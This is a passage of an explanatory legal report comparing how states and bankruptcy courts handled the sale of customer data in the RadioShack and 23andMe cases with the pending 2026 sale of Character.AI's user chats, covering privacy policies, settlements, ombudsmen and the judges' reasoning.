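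Texas led the opposition to RadioShack's sale of customer data, and 38 states eventually joined. Apple objected separately that RadioShack did not own the data of customers who had bought Apple products, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015).

The Federal Trade Commission also stepped in. Jessica Rich (2015), its director of consumer protection, wrote to Frejka that a sale could be deceptive. She said her concerns would be "greatly diminished" under four conditions, which she took from the Toysmart settlement:

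- RadioShack would not sell the data on its own.
- The buyer would be in much the same business.
- The buyer would agree to follow RadioShack's privacy policies.
- The buyer would get customers' consent before making any important change to how those policies applied to the old data.

Alternatively, RadioShack could ask customers for consent and delete the data of everyone who did not give it.

RadioShack, the states and the buyer, General Wireless, reached a settlement in mediation from 14 to 16 May, in which Frejka also took part. Judge Shannon approved the settlement on 20 May, according to JD Supra. *Transferring Customer Data in an Asset Sale* (Meyer, Heuga and colleagues, 2015) reports that the court approved the whole $26.2 million sale on 4 June.

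The settlement cut the data down and set rules for moving the rest:

- **Purchases.** The buyer got 7 of the 21 details, such as the product, price and date, and only for the previous five years.
- **Email addresses.** It got only those that had been active in the previous two years.
- **Exclusions.** It got no phone numbers, payment card numbers or dates of birth.
- **Opting out by email.** Before a record with an email address moved, the customer received a message and had seven days to refuse. If the message bounced, the record stayed behind.
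- **Deletion.** RadioShack had to destroy the email customers' records that it did not transfer, once no lawsuit required it to keep them, and certify that it had done so.
- **Later use.** The buyer had to follow RadioShack's old policy, which barred any resale, and could change it only for customers who opted in.

The Texas Attorney General's Office announced that RadioShack would destroy the "overwhelming bulk" of its consumer data. The settlement did remove most categories of data, leaving about 10 of more than 170, but it is less clear that it removed most customers. It seems to have let the buyer keep most of the about 59 million records on offer that had a postal address but no email address. Those customers could opt out on RadioShack's website or through a toll-free number, but the buyer had to tell them this by post only if it chose to write to them within two years.

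### 23andMe, 2025

23andMe tested customers' saliva and told them about their ancestry and health risks. It filed for bankruptcy in Missouri in March 2025, partly because of lawsuits over a 2023 data breach that affected about 7 million people. It had genetic data from more than 15 million customers, and saliva samples and health survey answers from many of them.

23andMe's privacy statement had always allowed customers' information to be sold along with the company, but earlier versions also said that 23andMe did not "sell, lease, or rent" a person's information without explicit consent. Character.AI's policy similarly combines a promise not to sell information with an exception for a sale of the business.

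#### The ombudsman and the states

23andMe first asked the court to rule that it did not need a privacy ombudsman, but Judge Brian Walsh did not agree. The parties then accepted one, and the US Trustee appointed Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis.

Richards filed a report of more than 200 pages on 11 June. He thought it very unlikely that a typical customer had understood what the privacy statement allowed in a bankruptcy, according to Loeb & Loeb (2025), and he could not say for certain that the sale fitted the company's policies. He recommended that 23andMe get each customer's separate consent before transferring their data. If the judge would not require that, he recommended that the buyer be allowed to hold the data but not use it until the customer agreed. Customers had also written to Richards about trouble deleting their accounts, The Record reports.

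Two days before the report, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued 23andMe in the bankruptcy court, asking the judge to declare whether the company had the right to sell genetic data without each customer's informed consent. In a separate filing, *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025), they wrote that they did not oppose every sale. They argued that a right to delete data was not enough, because many customers did not know about it and a new owner could later remove it.

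#### The bids and the buyer's commitments

Seven bidders took part in the May auction, which opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won with $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up to buy the company, was the backup bidder at $146 million. TTAM then offered $305 million, and Regeneron declined to bid again.

TTAM agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policy and to preserve "in perpetuity" customers' right to delete their data or leave its research programme. It would follow privacy laws even where they exempt non-profits like itself, withhold personal information from insurers, accept limits on future sales, and set up a privacy advisory board. Customers would get two years of identity-theft monitoring and an email about their rights at least two days before the sale closed.

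Most of the objecting states then settled or stopped actively opposing the sale. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to fight it.

#### The judge's reasoning

The five states relied on laws that require a customer's separate consent before a testing company passes on genetic data. To avoid this requirement, 23andMe planned to move its business into a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. In his *Memorandum Opinion* of 27 June, Judge Walsh accepted that the data would formally be transferred. But he held that a company's own subsidiary was not the kind of outsider these laws were meant to cover, and that the laws did not regulate who could own a testing company.

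He also declined to require consent on his own initiative, for three reasons:

1. Customers would deal with the same business, staff and privacy policy as before, under a familiar leader.
2. TTAM might refuse to complete the purchase if it had to get everyone's consent.
3. 23andMe could instead reorganise under a Chapter 11 plan and give TTAM its shares. No data would move, so nobody would have to consent. This might cost another $20 million, and TTAM's new privacy commitments would not apply.

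California tried to stop the sale while it appealed. Walsh refused, saying Californians "remain free to delete their accounts and data at any time" (Insurance Journal (2025)). A federal district judge allowed only a short pause, and the appeals court declined to extend it, according to White and Williams' *23andMe Sale Update*. The sale then closed. The states dropped their lawsuit on 30 July, and California dropped its appeal in August (Bloomberg Law, *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe’s Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025)).

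A year later, 42 attorneys general settled their claims over the data breach for $18 million. The terms of the 2025 sale already included many protections that the states would probably have sought in a settlement, according to *Attorney General Ellison reaches multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). TTAM now calls itself the 23andMe Research Institute.

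### The three cases side by side

| | RadioShack | 23andMe | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of data | Contact details and purchases; 117 million records | DNA results, saliva samples and health surveys; about 13 million customers by the sale hearing | Private chats; at least 21.6 million US accounts |
| Wording of the promise | "We will not sell or rent" the data "to anyone at any time" | Data may be "accessed, sold or transferred" in a bankruptcy or asset sale | "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", with a business-transfer clause |
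| Minors' data | No separate rule in the settlement | Not an issue in the judge's opinion | At least 2.1 million accounts |
| Buyer | General Wireless, affiliate of a hedge fund | Non-profit led by the co-founder | New company owned by a venture fund |
| Ombudsman | Elise Frejka, who joined the mediation | Neil Richards, who urged separate consent | Lucy Thomson; no public report by 6 December |
| States' demand | No sale that broke the promise | Informed consent from every customer | Rejection of the deal or, failing that, exclusions and safeguards |
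| Data excluded | Phone numbers, 14 purchase details, older email addresses | Only what customers deleted | Accounts of under-18s, according to the company |
| Consent or opt-out | Seven-day opt-out by email; opt-out online or by phone | Right to delete before and after the sale | Option to delete an account; no request for consent |
| Result | Sale approved with the settlement's limits | Sale approved with the buyer's commitments | Awaiting the judge's decision on 6 December |

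### Whether the states stopped a sale or changed its terms

The states did not stop either of the earlier sales, but they clearly changed RadioShack's, because the settlement removed from the sale specific data that the company had offered a few weeks before.

The states' effect on 23andMe's sale is harder to judge. Missouri's attorney general at the time, Andrew Bailey, called the buyer's commitments a "direct result" of the states' challenge, according to Sun Times News' *Attorney General Bailey secures privacy protections in sale of 23andMe*. But the states' own objection of 9 June says the buyer would adopt all of 23andMe's existing policies, so customers would have kept their right to delete their data for at least a while even without the lawsuit. The states can more plausibly claim credit for making that right permanent and for the limits on resale.

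Invitae, like 23andMe a genetic-testing company, sold its genetic data in a 2024 bankruptcy. Walsh notes that no party opposed the sale on privacy grounds or even asked for an ombudsman. The court therefore had no occasion to examine how the buyer would treat the data. The buyer may have treated it well, and this is only one case, but it suggests that a sale can go through without that review when nobody objects.

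In the larger RadioShack and 23andMe cases, the states got their results by bargaining before the judge ruled. The five states that held out against 23andMe's sale lost on the issue of consent, and California then failed in three courts to delay the closing. This should encourage the Character.AI coalition to settle, even for much less than it demanded, if the company and buyer are willing. By 6 December, the coalition had one day left before the hearing.

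The exclusion of under-18s' accounts is the coalition's closest equivalent to the cuts in the customer data sold by RadioShack. By the time the judge ruled, the coalition had obtained less for adults than the states had in either earlier case.

### What a promise to keep the old policy was worth

General Wireless, which bought RadioShack, and TTAM, which bought 23andMe, both agreed to follow the old company's privacy policy. How much such a promise protects customers depends on the policy's terms. RadioShack's policy barred any sale of customer data, so General Wireless could not resell it. 23andMe's policy allowed the data to be transferred in a later sale of the business, so TTAM had to accept extra limits on future sales.

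Walsh gave TTAM's promise considerable weight. He declined to require consent mainly because little would change for customers, and he could hardly have concluded that if TTAM had been free to drop the policy the next day.

Smirks and Pangs made no such promise in its November contract. The sale would meet one of the FTC's four conditions for RadioShack, because the buyer would get Character.AI's chats together with the app, not on their own. It arguably meets the condition about the buyer's line of business too, since the buyer is a new company with no other business but plans to run the same service. The buyer had not publicly agreed to the other two conditions, which were to follow the old policy and to ask for consent before changing it.

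These last two conditions protect people after a sale. Rich reasoned that a buyer who met all four would essentially be a new owner of the business, not just the highest bidder for its data. Character Technologies argues similarly that its deal is the transfer of a running service, but it does not accept the duties that came with that argument in RadioShack's case.

A promise to keep Character.AI's privacy policy would still protect users less than General Wireless's promise did, because Character.AI's policy has a business-transfer clause. The states would also need a ban on selling the chats separately and a rule that binds any later owner. General Wireless, which bought RadioShack, went bankrupt in 2017, and the brand has had two more owners since 2020.

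### What the 23andMe ruling means for the states' arguments

Walsh's opinion does not bind Judge Shannon, but it deals with several of the same questions. It helps the states most on the question of whether they can enforce their laws at all. 23andMe argued that a privacy policy permitting a sale freed it from state limits on selling personal data. Walsh rejected this, pointing out that a company with a loose policy would then have more freedom than one with no policy.

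He drew partly on a 1997 decision that Judge Shannon does have to follow, because it came from the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. The court ruled that a bankrupt estate could not sell a legal claim because state law prohibited such sales.

On the privacy policy itself, the opinion mostly helps Character.AI:

- Only the formal policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing counts under the special rule for personal data. Older versions do not, and neither do reassuring statements elsewhere.
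- A clause about selling the company's assets covers a bankruptcy sale even if it does not mention bankruptcy.
- Walsh would have allowed the sale even under 23andMe's older privacy statements, some of which said that the company did not sell personal information without consent.
- The federal law that makes a bankrupt company obey state law in managing its property does not govern a sale of the business.

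But Walsh notes in passing that the states in the 23andMe case did not argue that the sale would deceive customers under consumer-protection law. That is one of the main arguments against Character.AI, so his ruling leaves it open. In another respect, the states' case is weaker than it was in 2025. Several of them had laws that specifically required consent to transfer genetic data, and they still lost. They have cited no equivalent law for adults' chats.

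Most of the facts that persuaded Walsh are absent from Character.AI's sale. Disney has hired most of the staff, an investment fund will own the buyer, and the November contract did not preserve the privacy policy. Character Technologies has not publicly proposed a way to reorganise without transferring the chats. Judge Shannon could therefore agree with all of Walsh's legal reasoning and still decide that Character.AI's users need more protection.

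### How chats differ from purchase records and genomes

RadioShack's data was in separate fields, so the parties could remove the phone numbers and leave the rest. A chat is harder to separate this way because the message itself is the sensitive part.

RadioShack's time limits would work much better for chats. If Character.AI transferred only accounts active in the previous two years, it would leave out many of the people least likely to hear about the sale. The rule about bounced emails would also help, because people who can't receive a warning can't refuse. For users it can email, Character.AI could copy the seven-day opt-out almost unchanged. The opt-out did not hold up the RadioShack sale, because the buyer had up to 60 days after closing to send the emails, and the data was transferred only afterwards.

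A person cannot change their genome, whereas a chat from 2023 may describe a problem that its writer has since overcome. Both kinds of data can expose other people. A genome reveals things about relatives who never took a test, and users write in their chats about their parents, partners and friends.

A chat is easier to use for blackmail or gossip than a file of someone's DNA, because anyone who can read can understand it, while most people would learn little from the DNA. A chat also records what someone thought and did, which a genome does not. 23andMe customers had reason to fear that an insurer might get their results, but a Character.AI user might worry just as much about a colleague or an ex-husband reading their chats.

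Deleting an account may protect Character.AI users less well than it protected 23andMe's customers. Customers deleted about 1.9 million 23andMe accounts, roughly one in eight, between the bankruptcy filing and the sale hearing. Walsh cited this as evidence that people knew about the case. 23andMe had also sent notices to current and former customers, a step Character Technologies avoided as too expensive. Unlike RadioShack's customers, a Character.AI user who deletes an account may leave traces in models the company has already trained on the chats.

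### Where the comparison fails

The RadioShack and 23andMe cases are finished, but the court had not approved Character.AI's sale by 6 December 2026, so any comparison of results is provisional. Thomson's advice could still change the outcome, though she had less than three weeks to prepare it, compared with about six weeks for Richards's report on 23andMe.

Judge Shannon's part in the RadioShack case is weak evidence of what he will do now. He approved a settlement that everyone had accepted, so he never had to decide whether the states were right about RadioShack's promise to its customers. That promise also explicitly ruled out selling their data, which gave the states a much stronger bargaining position than they have now.

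Wojcicki was an unusual buyer for 23andMe. She had founded the company, spent more than $300 million of her own money on it, and wanted to run it as a non-profit. A venture fund has to earn a return for its investors, so it may resist limits that she accepted. Character.AI's price was also far lower, at $24.7 million in cash, so a condition costing $1 million would equal a larger share of the price.

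The RadioShack settlement has no rule for minors, and Walsh's opinion in 23andMe does not discuss them. Judge Shannon would have to decide for himself how to treat a chat that someone wrote at 15 on an account with an adult's date of birth.
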